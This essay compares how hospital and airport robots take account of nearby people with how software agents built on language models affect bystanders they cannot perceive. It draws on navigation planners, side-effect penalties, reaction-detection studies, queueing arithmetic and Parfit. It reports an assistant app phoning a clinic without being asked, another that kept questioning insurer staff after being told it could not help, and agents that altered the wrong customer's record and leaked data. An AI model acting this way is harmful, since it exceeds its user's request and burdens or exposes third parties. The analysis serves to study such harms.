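# Why the effects of software agents on bystanders are harder to see than those of robots

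## Bystanders and how a robot takes account of them

Human-aware planning is the part of robotics that deals with machines moving among people, such as delivery carts in hospitals and floor cleaners in airports. A human-aware robot has a goal, usually a place to reach, and its planner also takes into account the safety, comfort and convenience of the people nearby. A software agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that completes tasks by taking actions through digital tools, such as sending messages, filing requests and changing shared records. Its actions also affect people other than its user. But while a robot's sensors detect whoever is in front of it, a software agent usually gets input only from its user and its tools. Roboticists have spent decades working out how a machine should treat the people it meets, and most of their methods start from a sensor reading.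 How much of that work applies to a software agent depends on what information the agent lacks without those sensors.

A *bystander* is a person affected by an agent's action who neither uses the agent nor gave it the task. The *user* is the person or organisation the agent acts for. In robotics, *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) calls people who encounter a robot without using it "incidentally co-present persons". For software, *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term non-user for someone who never operates the assistant but becomes involved through stored information, sensing in a shared space, or exposure to what the assistant says or does. The robotics term requires physical presence, but the software term cannot, because a person whose emails an assistant reads may be in another city.

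A *side effect* is a change an agent causes that is not part of its task. If a delivery robot makes a porter wait at a door, the wait is a side effect. A *copy* is one running instance of an agent, and a *fleet* is all the copies of one product or model running over a given period. Copies often share a model and so behave alike. If one tends to phone a clinic twice, the others probably do too.

### A robot in a hospital corridor

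When a robot carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards, its user is the hospital, and its bystanders are the nurses, patients and visitors in the corridor. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) cites pilots of such robots in three European hospitals and a six-month comparison of manual and robot delivery at a single centre. It cautions that results do not transfer directly from one hospital to another, because they depend on layout, handoff procedures and local workflow.

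The survey by Mirsky, Xiao and colleagues (2020), *Prevention and Resolution of Conflicts in Social Navigation*, treats people as social entities as well as moving obstacles. It centres on conflicts, in which a robot and a pedestrian will collide unless at least one of them changes direction or speed. A robot can prevent a conflict from a distance by choosing another path, or resolve it at close quarters by braking and turning. Francis, Pérez-D’Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, ask for more than the absence of collisions. They define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adapting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it does not get worse, and may even improve. They list eight principles, including safety, comfort, politeness and legibility (moving so that others can tell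 what the robot is about to do). The last principle, context, determines how much the others matter. For example, politeness matters less for a robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor than for one delivering mail, because reaching the doctor is more important.

*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a control loop that serves this aim in a four-legged robot. A detector marks each person in the camera images, a tracker follows them, keeping the last 40 frames, and a laser scanner measures their distance. The software estimates each person's direction and speed from successive positions, and a prediction network generates 20 samples of how people might move over the next 2.4 seconds. The planner adds these predictions to a map of obstacles, penalizes ground where somebody is likely to be soon, and draws up three to six distinct paths to the goal. A vision-language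 model, which takes in images and text together, then picks the path that interrupts people least. As the robot moves, the planner draws up new paths from new sensor readings. Because the vision-language model takes time to answer, the system looks for the current path closest to the model's choice instead of following that choice directly.

A robot has to detect people before it can take account of them. Sorokoletova and Iocchi (2024), in *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning*, ran a human-aware planner through simulated hospital corridors, doorways and intensive care wards. The planner takes account only of people within a set radius, so a patient farther away has no effect on the plan. Within that radius, it works out trajectories for the two nearest people who are moving. When there are no people, it runs in a mode that needs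 less computation and plans for the robot alone. If the robot gets stuck facing someone in a narrow corridor, it backs up slowly until it finds room, then waits for the person to pass or for a timer to run out.

*Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination* (2026) reviews several planners that reason further ahead and notes that each still depends on the sensed positions of specific people. The method it proposes is an exception, because it computes social costs from the static map alone, before the robot encounters anyone.

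Observing and replanning also give the robot evidence about how people respond to it. A person who steps back, frowns or says "careful" gives a *reaction signal*, a visible or audible response from which a robot can infer that something is wrong. *TRACER* (2026), a navigation method for several robots at once, keeps evidence of people's responses from one round of planning to the next. It predicted responses and chose moves in light of them better than a version that discarded the evidence each round. Compared with a planner that pursued only task progress, it substantially reduced safety risks and negative effects on people, but made moderately less progress on the task.

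Robots in real crowds do less well at this, and sensing bystanders is evidently not enough to make a robot considerate of them. Brown and colleagues recorded six hours of video of two cleaning systems in a large European airport. The robots were technically proficient but still disrupted the people around them, partly because they could not tell who was walking with whom or what a particular spot was for. Sometimes a robot halted abruptly, people nearby halted in response, and then nobody knew whether to go or wait. In much of the earlier fieldwork that the researchers review, passers-by adjust to the robots by clearing space and changing course, and in Tallinn they helped delivery robots out of the snow. A planner that scored only clearance and travel time would count many of these encounters as successes.

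### An assistant that contacts clinics

The AI developer Anthropic reserves the word "agent" for systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use, as opposed to workflows, in which code written in advance determines the steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how such a system works, using OpenAI's programming agent as the example. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either an answer or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model outputs a message to the user instead of another tool call, and control returns to the user.

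Robots and software agents both repeat a loop of taking in information, choosing an action, acting, and taking in the result. A robot that has just moved gets a new picture of the corridor with the people still in it, whereas a software agent gets the output of a tool, which contains whatever the tool's designer chose to include.

Suppose a user with a bad knee asks an assistant for the earliest appointment it can find. The assistant looks up eight clinics, phones five and fills in web forms for the other three. It provisionally accepts two slots, confirms the better one and never releases the other. The tool results show that the calls went through and that Tuesday at 9.40 is booked. The bystanders are the receptionists who took the calls, the callers waiting on hold, and the patient who could have had the unreleased slot. Only the receptionists appear in the assistant's input. Meanwhile,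 thousands of copies of the assistant are doing the same for other users, and their calls add to the wait at every front desk they reach.

The case is invented but realistic. *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, expects patients to start using such agents and thinks health systems must either block them or build their own. *왜 시키지도 않은 전화를…선 넘는 'AI 비서'* (Hong (홍)), a report for the broadcaster SBS, describes a call that an assistant app has already made in South Korea. A woman had asked the app only to find a nearby clinic for her boyfriend, but it phoned one to book him in. The clinic said that it took no bookings and that he should just come. The app then asked how long the wait was, who the doctor was and what to bring, and promised to send him over that morning. The boyfriend said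 he had never wanted it to call and was embarrassed that it had.

Some bystanders are harder for an agent to find than a receptionist. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) concerns agents that make irreversible changes to other people's records. When a lookup hid a second matching record, or gave only the number of matches, many agents changed whichever record they could see. In a retail test designed with two matching customers, when the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account and leaked their data. Showing every match reduced both errors, though even a masked listing revealed the other customer's street name. The other customer was a bystander in the strict sense, and when the second record was hidden, the agent had no sign that two customers matched.

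Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of assistants that end up involving people other than their user, and counted 100 of 123 cases of involvement as direct. That category includes people who receive an assistant's messages, so the receptionist would belong there. The patient who loses a slot fits none of their five pathways well. The counts suggest that researchers have paid the least attention to the people furthest from the conversation, though they don't measure how often each kind of involvement happens in practice.

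### From an effect to a change in behaviour

For an effect on a bystander to change what an agent does, information has to travel. The journey has four steps:

1. Somebody knows that the action touches, or will touch, a particular person or group. That somebody may be the agent, its user or its developer, and the knowledge may come from a sensor, a record or plain reasoning.
2. Somebody notices the effect.
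3. Somebody traces it to the agent.
4. The agent changes course, or its developer changes the agent.

The order can vary, since a complaint may be the first sign that the action touched anyone at all.

A robot in a corridor can, within a couple of seconds, detect a nurse with a trolley, notice that she has stopped short, infer that it was the cause and plan a wider path. The cause is hardly in doubt, because nothing else was moving towards her. If the software misses her reaction, she can still see the robot and complain to whoever runs it.

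In another episode in Hong's report, an assistant rang the call centre of South Korea's national health insurer on a user's behalf. The adviser explained that the user would have to phone in person, but the assistant kept asking general questions. Staff were allowed to hang up only on callers who were abusive or harassing them, so they had to keep answering. They noticed the effect and could easily trace it, because the caller had introduced itself as an AI assistant. After they complained, the insurer changed its rules to let staff hang up on AI callers. This gave the bystanders some relief, but nothing in the episode required the assistant or its developer to change anything.

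Robots and software agents differ in four ways, each of which interrupts the journey at a different point. An effect is *remote* when the agent can't perceive the bystander at all and has to learn who is affected by some means other than observation. The assistant can partly perceive the receptionist on the phone, because the model can detect irritation in an answer, but the effect on the next caller in the queue is remote.

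An effect is *delayed* when it appears only after the copy that caused it has finished. If the assistant writes its closing message on Monday and the unreleased slot goes unused on Thursday, the clinic may well notice, but that copy is no longer running and cannot fix the problem.

An effect is *aggregated* when many actions, each small on its own, produce it together. Staff at a front desk won't notice one extra call, and when many extra calls jam the lines, they can't trace the problem to any one of them. Tracing can be hard even with a single assistant. Chen and colleagues point out that one consequential action may combine a user's request, other people's messages, stored memory, retrieved evidence and several tool operations, which makes it difficult for the people affected to tell which of these produced the outcome.

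An effect is *not fed back* when somebody has noticed it, and perhaps knows which agent was responsible, but there is no working *return channel*. A return channel is a route for that information to reach the agent or the people who can change the agent.

These four properties often occur together in software, but they are separate. A bounced email, for example, was sent to a remote address, but the sender learns of the failure within seconds. Robots can also affect bystanders in ways that are hard to see. Thirty delivery robots could slow a hospital's lifts for everyone even if none of them blocked a door.

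There are at least four views on which of the four steps is the real obstacle. These views are reconstructions from several literatures, mostly on narrower questions about robots or software, and no single published debate divides along these lines. The first view is that consideration depends on seeing people react, so an agent without reaction signals lacks the main thing that lets a robot behave well around strangers. The second is that small effects from many copies add up to a harm that exists only in the total, so no single agent can detect it, however much it perceives. The third, more hopeful view is that software can already keep detailed records of what it does, but there is no way to report effects on bystanders back to anyone who could act on them. The fourth is that an agent can plan for people it cannot see by working out, before it acts, who is likely to be affected.

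## The view that consideration depends on seeing people react

According to the first of these views, a robot can treat strangers well because its sensors show where people are, so the planner can keep out of their way, and how they respond, so the robot can correct mistakes that its designers never thought of. A software agent has no such information about anyone outside the conversation. A more capable model or a kinder instruction wouldn't make up for this, because neither adds information about the person affected.

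### What a robot's planner charges for

An ordinary motion planner looks for a short path that touches nothing. Such a path can pass close behind someone's back, or follow a wall so that the robot suddenly appears beside them. *Navigation in the Presence of Humans* (Sisbot, Alami and colleagues, 2005) describes a planner designed to avoid both. The planner divides the floor into a grid, gives each cell a penalty and searches for the route with the lowest total.

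The penalty that the researchers call safety depends on the robot's distance from the person. It is highest where the person is and falls in a bell curve, reaching zero at about 3 metres for someone sitting and about 2 metres for someone standing, who can step aside more easily. The visibility penalty depends on how much effort the person would need to see the robot, so it is low for a cell they could see by moving only their eyes and high for a cell behind them. A separate hidden-zone penalty applies where an obstacle conceals the robot. It is high near the person and fades to zero at about 3 metres, which discourages the robot from emerging from behind a cupboard at close range.

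For a cell at coordinates (x, y), safety and visibility combine in a weighted sum:

Cost(x, y) = w₁ × Safety(x, y) + w₂ × Visibility(x, y)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each cost matters. For an urgent task, the planner can give visibility less weight so that the robot takes a quicker route behind someone's back. The hidden-zone cost, which has its own weight w₃, replaces this sum in any cell where only an obstacle keeps the person from seeing the robot.

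Suppose a nurse stands in a hospital corridor reading a chart. The numbers in this example are invented, but the calculation follows the paper's form. The safety cost is 100 at her position, 46 at one metre and 4 at two metres, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. The visibility cost at one metre is 80 directly behind her and 5 directly in front. With w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.4, a cell one metre behind her has a total cost of 0.6 × 46 + 0.4 × 80, or about 60. A cell one metre in front has a total cost of 0.6 × 46 + 0.4 × 5, or about 30, so the robot will go round the front unless the detour is long. If a tall linen trolley stands between her and the robot, the hidden-zone cost applies instead. With w₃ = 1 and a straight-line fall from 100 to zero over 3 metres, that cost is 67 at one metre.

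| Robot's position | Safety | Visibility | Hidden zone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m behind the nurse | 46 | 80 | not used | 60 |
| 1 m in front, in plain view | 46 | 5 | not used | 30 |
| 1 m in front, behind a trolley | not used | not used | 67 | 67 |
| 1 m behind the nurse, but the robot has not detected her | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most to this view. The planner's input is a map and a list of people, H₁ to Hₙ, each with a position and a posture. All three costs depend on that list, because they measure whether a cell is near, behind or hidden from a listed person. If the robot's cameras miss the nurse, the list is empty and the same cell's total drops from 60 to zero. Raising the weights makes no difference, because they are multiplied by zero. An empty corridor would produce the same result, so the output doesn't show that the planner has missed someone.

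Later planners in the same tradition also work this way. *A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner* (2007) takes into account people's field of vision and where they prefer a robot to be. *Human-Aware Navigation Planner for Diverse Human-Robot Contexts* (2021) puts a bell-curve penalty around each person and half of one behind their back, and cuts both to zero beyond 3 metres. The hospital planner that Sorokoletova and Iocchi tested with people standing still penalises passing in front of someone and passing behind them equally outside a radius of 1.5 metres. One exception, *Watch out! There may be a Human* (2022), adds "invisible humans" to a planner to allow for people the robot hasn't detected, an idea that belongs to the fourth view.

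The distance cutoffs make sense for a robot, because a cart several metres away seldom bothers anybody. But distance doesn't determine whom a software agent affects. An agent can make a patient lose an appointment whether it runs in the next room or on another continent. So even if designers could use the formula for software, they would need another way to decide whom to put in the list.

### The same zero in software

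Researchers who study artificial agents in general have their own counterpart to a social cost, the side-effect penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a common form. At each step the agent earns a reward for its task, minus a penalty for how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had been switched off:

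Total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The factor β sets the weight of the penalty for side effects. With a suitable β, an agent will walk round a vase instead of breaking it, because the detour loses little reward, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

The formula compares states of the world, but a working agent has to estimate those states from what it observes. Suppose the assistant phones a clinic for a user with a bad knee on a Monday when nobody else is trying to get through. On another Monday, a parent with a sick child waits four minutes longer because the assistant is holding the line. In both cases, the assistant observes only that the call connected and the receptionist offered a slot. Any penalty calculated from that input alone must be the same both times. A penalty for observed deviation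 therefore adds nothing for the parent's wait, whatever the value of β, just as the robot's planner adds nothing for the undetected nurse.

This zero-penalty argument is sound but limited. The second slot, which the assistant accepted and never released, leaves a trace because the tool results record the booking. A penalty that compared the clinic's diary with and without the agent could pick up the extra booking, though not the patient who would otherwise have taken it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) allows for such cases by classing side effects as fully observable, partially observable or unobserved. It adds that when an outside authority gives feedback, the agent may not need to observe the harm, because observing the conditions that lead to it can be enough. A clinic manager who knew about the queue could tell the developer that second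 calls before ten in the morning cause trouble, and the assistant would then only have to check the time. So an agent left to its own observations can't count an unobserved harm, but the harm may still be counted once other people are involved.

The same paper points out that an agent may observe a change without recognising it as a side effect. For example, a robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that anyone minds scratches. If the owner winces, the robot can learn from that reaction that someone does.

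### Mistakes that designers did not foresee

A cost function covers only what its designers thought of, and designers can guess wrongly about what people dislike. Sisbot and colleagues report a trial in which 38 volunteers took turns sitting in an armchair in a mock living room while a robot brought them the television remote from the front, the left or the right. The researchers expected people to prefer the front, where the robot stays in view throughout, but only six did, while 23 preferred the right and nine the left. About 80% liked the frontal approach least, possibly because their legs were stretched out in that direction. The planner's visibility cost is lowest in front of a person, so a robot that followed it closely could favour the approach that most of these volunteers liked least.

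A designer can use a questionnaire to correct a robot once, but a robot that could read people's reactions might keep correcting itself for as long as it worked, including on errors that no questionnaire had covered. Research on this idea defines an error as a mismatch between what a person expected of the robot and what it did, so a movement can be an error even if the robot carried out its program perfectly.

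Early laboratory results were encouraging. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) asked 23 people to teach a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta. The researchers had in fact programmed every movement in advance, including one in which the arm dropped a box. On average, people's faces began to change half a second after the error became clear. A small neural network, working from 17 facial muscle movements, detected the error about 3.25 seconds after it became clear, with 0.61 false alarms per trial. Two participants said they had seen the box fall but showed no visible reaction, and two others reacted so strongly to ordinary movements that their faces were little use as a signal. The researchers left all four out of the training data.

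### A robot that asks whether all is well

*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, January 2025) describes a robot arm that responded to people's reactions as it worked, rather than a detector that only ran on recorded data. The arm helped people build a bench from pipes and pack goods into boxes while two cameras filmed the person's face and a microphone picked up their speech. If more than half of a four-second window looked like a reaction to an error, and the arm was moving or had moved within the previous three seconds, it paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person said yes, the software became less sensitive for a while. A half-finished remark could also trigger the question, and the person could report an error outright at any time.

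Fourteen people worked with the version that read reactions, and 14 with one that relied entirely on their reports. The errors included fetching the wrong pipe and putting a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. The version that read reactions detected errors faster on average, taking 8.98 seconds against 11.22 in the building task and 4.78 against 6.74 in packing. Both versions caught every error in building, but in packing the version that relied on reports caught 91.7% while the other caught all of them. Participants who did the building task with the reaction-reading version were also more satisfied with how it handled errors.

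Reading faces explains only part of this improvement. Reactions led to 38.5% of the detections in building and 53.8% in packing, and people's own reports led to the rest. In packing, reactions were no faster than reports. People also reported errors sooner when working with the robot that asked questions, after 4.04 seconds instead of 6.74, and this was the larger change. One participant doubted that the robot could fix an error and had not planned to mention it until the robot asked. People apparently took the question as a sign that a complaint would have some effect.

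This result suggests that a weak signal becomes useful when the machine can follow it up with a question, which a software agent can also do. But the participants were the robot's partners in a shared task, not bystanders. They watched what it did, had a reason to correct it and had agreed to be filmed. The researchers calculated detection rates from the errors that participants said they had noticed, and excluded anyone who noticed none, so the experiment could not have revealed an effect that the participants missed.

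### Faces of people with no part in the task

*Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, December 2025) studied the reactions of people who were only watching. Each participant wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin. Software used these images to reconstruct the whole face as 52 measures of facial movement and three of head angle, and a second model then predicted whether the wearer was reacting to a failure. Thirty people watched 30 short videos, ten of a robot failing, ten of a person failing and ten in which nothing went wrong. Technical problems left usable data from 25 participants.

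The best model was right 65.8% of the time on people it had not been trained on. A model using facial features from an ordinary webcam was right 60.6% of the time. About 58% of the frames were neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have scored close to that on the same mix. Accuracy rose to 84.7% when the researchers trained the model on 5% of one person's data and tested it on the rest.

The gap between 65.8% and 84.7% is a serious problem for any robot that moves among strangers. Faces vary enough that a detector does much better with a sample from the person in front of it, and it has no sample from a passer-by. The participants, whom the researchers call bystanders, had no part in the events on the screen, but they had put on a camera, spent about five minutes copying facial movements to calibrate it, and then sat facing a monitor with nothing else to do. No robot was in the room,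 and nothing that happened in the videos affected them.

Zhou (2025), in *Perceived Appropriateness*, studied how people judge a robot that meets them in a narrow space, a situation closer to the hospital corridor. Without information about emotion and attention, a model identified how appropriate people found the robot's behaviour with 63% accuracy. Adding an algorithm's estimates of participants' emotion and attention raised this to 68%, and adding participants' own reports raised it to 79%. People's feelings are therefore informative, but the algorithm's estimates produced less than a third of the improvement that came from asking them.

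Zhou also found that people in narrow spaces mostly wanted the robot to move aside and stop, whatever it had done wrong. This weakens the case for reading reactions closely. If one response suits nearly every complaint, a designer can build it in, and the robot only needs to detect that it is in somebody's way.

### The coffee robot

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026), in which a robot arm sold capsule coffee in a university hallway for about three weeks. The arm ran six hours a day with no experimenter present. It sometimes made one of four planned errors, such as failing to put a cup under the machine, and also made unplanned ones. Customers stepped over a taped line, agreed to be recorded and ordered on a touch screen. The 49 participants took part in 39 complete interactions, alone or in groups of up to seven,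 and encountered 43 errors.

All but one of those errors, or 97.67%, drew a visible or audible reaction. When an error went uncorrected and led to others, the reactions often became more specific. In one case the arm dropped a capsule, went through the motions of putting it in the machine, and brewed plain hot water. A customer first said "Oh no", then explained that the machine couldn't make coffee without a capsule. In 58% of all errors, people volunteered more information than the fact that something had gone wrong. This is the best evidence for the view, because it shows people in an ordinary hallway diagnosing, without being asked, faults that the robot could not detect.

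However, two researchers arrived at the 97.67% by watching the recordings afterwards, marking where each error began and looking for a response, so it is not a detection rate. The robot made no use of the reactions. A machine in its place would have had to find them among everything else people were doing, and the most common ones did not help distinguish an error from normal operation. The first column of figures below gives the share of the 43 errors that drew each signal, and the second gives the share of the 39 interactions in which the signal appeared outside errors.

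| Signal | During errors | Outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Using a phone | 5% | 38% |

The two columns count different things, so the comparison is rough. Still, a detector that relied on smiles would have been wrong constantly, while one that relied on grimaces would have missed about four errors in five. The most useful signal was people reaching in to help, which a customer waiting for coffee has more reason to do than somebody walking past. Smiles and remarks also had causes unrelated to the robot, including friends, phones and people going by. Some customers reacted to things the robot was meant to do, such as gripping a cup tightly, and took them for mistakes.

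Participants used their phones in 38% of interactions but during only 5% of errors, so most customers were apparently paying attention when something went wrong. This weakens the objection, raised by the researchers, that phone use could make reactions less useful in everyday settings. But these customers were waiting for a drink they had ordered, and people who weren't expecting one might well have kept looking at their screens.

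Timing is a more serious difficulty. Participants first reacted an average of 18.81 seconds after they could have recognised the error (standard deviation 36.56 seconds). Because the spread is nearly twice the average, a few very late reactions probably raised the average, and the typical reaction came sooner. Even so, the average is far longer than the half second in the laboratory. A coffee machine can still be corrected after 19 seconds, but in that time a delivery robot moving at one metre a second would travel 19 metres down the corridor, and the person it had inconvenienced might be out of sight.

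People also stopped responding as they got used to the robot. In about 46% of the 13 interactions with more than one error, participants looked at their phones, read the consent forms or walked away. Three of the seven people who came back for more coffee also lost interest. In a hospital, nurses would meet the robot every day and so bear most of its side effects, but on this evidence they might give it fewer signals than a first-time visitor would. Lone customers also volunteered information about just 15% of errors, against 96% for groups, because much of the commentary was people talking to each other.

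Bystanders hardly appear in the study. The researchers analysed only participants' behaviour and discarded the speech of passers-by. They also left out people who came up to the robot but never ordered, even though someone who gives up and leaves may be responding to it. Some of this was justified. The camera that detected people approaching stored no video, so that nobody would be recorded without agreeing to it. A robot that read the reactions of everyone in a corridor would have to analyse the faces of people who hadn't agreed to it. Researchers therefore have the strongest reason not to film the people whose reactions would matter most to this view.

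### Knowing that someone is there

This view confuses detecting people with seeing them react. The planner by Sisbot and colleagues uses no reaction signals. It needs people's positions and the direction they are facing, and its designers set the costs it uses to compare paths beforehand. The robot gives the nurse room because it has detected her, and it would do so even if her face never moved. So a good deal of considerate behaviour depends on knowing who is there, and a camera is only one way to find out. A software agent might learn who is affected from a calendar or by reasoning about what a clinic is, which is the approach the fourth view takes. But detection isn't sufficient, since the airport cleaning robots detected people and still disrupted them.

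Seeing people react also gives a robot the chance to correct an error that nobody anticipated. The experiments support this for customers and work partners, who stay nearby, pay attention and want the machine to succeed. None of the experiments measured whether a robot treated a passer-by better because it had read that person's face. So far, there is much less evidence for a robot that notices a stranger's frown and adjusts, which defenders of the view often have in mind, than for one that keeps its distance. Robots therefore have a real advantage over software agents in detecting bystanders, but it is largely unproven that they gain a further advantage from seeing bystanders' reactions.

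The view does give a software agent useful guidance about the people it contacts directly. It can notice reactions in a receptionist's voice or a curt email. The assistant that rang South Korea's health insurer received such a signal in the adviser's answer but carried on. With the robot arm that helped build the bench, a possible sign of trouble stopped the action and prompted a question. An assistant on the phone could similarly ask whether it should stop, with almost no effort.

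The zero-penalty argument still holds for the callers waiting behind the assistant, and learning from reactions could even leave them worse off. An assistant trained to avoid irritated voices might learn to fill in web forms instead of phoning. It would then get fewer complaints, but the clinic's staff would still have to process every form, and other patients would still have to wait for them to finish.

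## The view that small effects from many copies escape every single agent

According to another view, even if the assistant could detect every caller waiting behind it, this would do the callers little good, because the harm comes from many actions together. A copy that phones a clinic once does what any patient might do. The trouble starts when several copies phone the same clinic in the same hour without any information about one another. There are likely to be many copies because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out, developers can spread the vast cost of training a system over millions of instances.

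### One enquiry each

The simplest textbook model of a queue gives the average time that an enquiry takes, including both the wait and the answer:

Mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a clinic's front desk can handle 20 enquiries an hour and receives 15, each takes an average of 1/(20 − 15) of an hour, or 12 minutes. If four more people an hour look for an appointment through an assistant, and each person's copy sends the clinic one enquiry, the desk receives 19 an hour and the average time rises to 1/(20 − 19), or one hour.

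| Enquiries per hour | Mean time for each | Time that the latest addition costs all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 minutes | |
| 16 | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 17 | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 170 minutes |
| 19 | 60 minutes | 540 minutes |

The last column gives the number of other enquiries multiplied by the extra minutes each one takes. In the bottom row, 18 enquiries each take 30 minutes longer, which adds up to nine hours of other people's time for every hour the desk is open.

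Waits grow this fast because calls arrive unevenly, and the desk needs quiet minutes to work through each bunch. At 15 enquiries an hour it can handle five more, but at 19 it can handle only one more, so a backlog from nine o'clock may still be there at noon.

Callers to a real clinic would seldom wait the full hour. The model assumes a single queue, calls at random moments and callers who never hang up. Even under those assumptions, the clinic would have to stay open for days without a break before the queue reached its average length at 19 enquiries an hour, and clinics close in the evening. But in most queues, as in the table, each additional enquiry lengthens the wait by more than the one before as the desk gets busier.

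None of the four copies can be singled out as the cause of the long wait. Any one of them would have added three minutes on its own, but adds 30 when the other three are also calling. A developer that first tested the assistant with a few users would probably see only the three-minute delay.

A copy on hold gets some evidence that the desk is overloaded, because it has to wait too. Computers on a network already send less when they detect delays. But a long wait doesn't show whether the cause is other copies, a flu outbreak or a receptionist off sick, and a copy that fills in a web form doesn't wait at all. More information could still help, because a copy that knew the desk's capacity and current load could calculate that one more call would do harm. However, it would need a count of everything reaching the desk, which it couldn't get from a camera or by detecting irritation in the receptionist's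 voice.

### Harms too rare for one copy to notice

Other harms come from a single message, but so rarely that one copy has almost no chance of learning about them. Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 harms somebody and that 2% of the people harmed complain. A copy that sends 10 messages receives an average of 10 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.0002 complaints, or one complaint for every 5,000 copies. A fleet that sends a million messages harms 1,000 people and receives 20 complaints on average.

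If each copy sends 10 messages, that fleet consists of 100,000 copies. About 20 of them cause a complaint, and each complaint looks like an isolated mishap until somebody puts them together. The total also makes changes in the rate of harm easier to detect. If an update doubled that rate, the fleet's complaints would rise from about 20 to about 40, which chance would not easily explain, while a single copy's expected number would rise only from 0.0002 to 0.0004.

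Adding up complaints works less well for the clinic's queue, because no single message harmed the people on hold, and they are more likely to blame the clinic than an assistant they have never heard of. Somebody has to measure the load on the desk to find this kind of harm.

Delay makes these effects harder to trace. Suppose a patient gives up on Monday after half an hour on hold, and her infection is worse by Thursday. By then the copies that were calling have finished, and their developer may have changed the model. A new copy has no record of those calls unless the software stored one. A robot that blocked a doorway on Monday would still be in the building. Anyone looking for the cause of the patient's delay would have to consider all 152 enquiries the desk received that day (19 an hour for eight hours), most of them from people.

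Some delayed effects can still be repaired. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* raises the possibility that one agent could reverse another's side effect. A new copy could release the appointment that an earlier copy left booked, if it had the earlier copy's records while someone else could still use the slot.

### Requests that cost the sender almost nothing

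Patients rarely phone eight clinics, because waiting on hold is tedious. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, explains why agents weaken this limit. Computing power constrains an agent more than time does, so it can run many negotiations at once and continue them for longer. One of the paper's examples is an agent that starts negotiating for a summer rental about 18 months ahead.

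The economists warn that using an agent can be rational for each person and still leave people worse off overall, because agents burden others. Their main example is job applications. When a customised cover letter takes almost no effort to produce, applicants may flood employers, who then spend more on screening and find it harder to pick the right candidate. Applications, messages and offers also become less useful as signals, since sending one no longer shows that the sender made an effort. Shahidi and colleagues expect website owners to face rising traffic costs for the same reason. These are mostly predictions, and the economists leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

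Bhatt makes a related argument about small questions in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*. An agent that can't see the physical world asks people to observe it on its behalf. It might ask a senior nurse whether a consultant can take another complex case this week, or ask a local resident to photograph the water level near a bridge. Each question takes little time, but Bhatt writes that "the harm is in the composition". He expects the burden to fall hardest on people who answer quickly, because agents will learn to ask them first.

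Bhatt's most striking case is an agent that reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. The case only partly supports the view, because a single agent made all the calls and could have counted them, though each restaurant may have received only one. Bhatt proposes limiting how many questions an agent may put to people in an hour. That would have restrained this agent but would not help the clinic, where each copy sends one enquiry. Any limit that allows an agent even one phone call would let all four enquiries through. Limiting the number of enquiries each desk receives would suit the clinic better.

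### Acts that do no harm on their own

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic treatment of such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, each victim attached to a machine. One turn of a machine's switch increases the pain too little for the victim to notice, but a thousand turns cause agony. At first, each torturer turns the switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. Later, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse.

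Parfit held that the torturers act just as wrongly. He argued that one should ask both whether an act will harm people by itself and whether it belongs to a set of acts that together harm them.

The view fits cover letters well. One more polished letter makes no noticeable difference to any employer, but a million of them can make letters useless as a guide to who really wants the job. Even an agent with full information would find that its own letter has a negligible effect, so it would have a reason to hold back only if it considered all the letters together. The clinic's queue is different because the last enquiry in the table adds nine hours to other callers' waiting. A copy with full information about the queue would have a reason to hold back even if it considered only its own effect. The view is therefore strongest for harms like the loss of a useful signal and somewhat weaker for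 congestion, the example people usually give.

Parfit's fuller principle applies to people who know what the set of acts will do and believe that enough others will take part. A copy may have the general information that many other copies exist, but it seldom has information about this clinic on this morning. Its developer is much better placed to find out, so the developer is easier to hold responsible under Parfit's principle.

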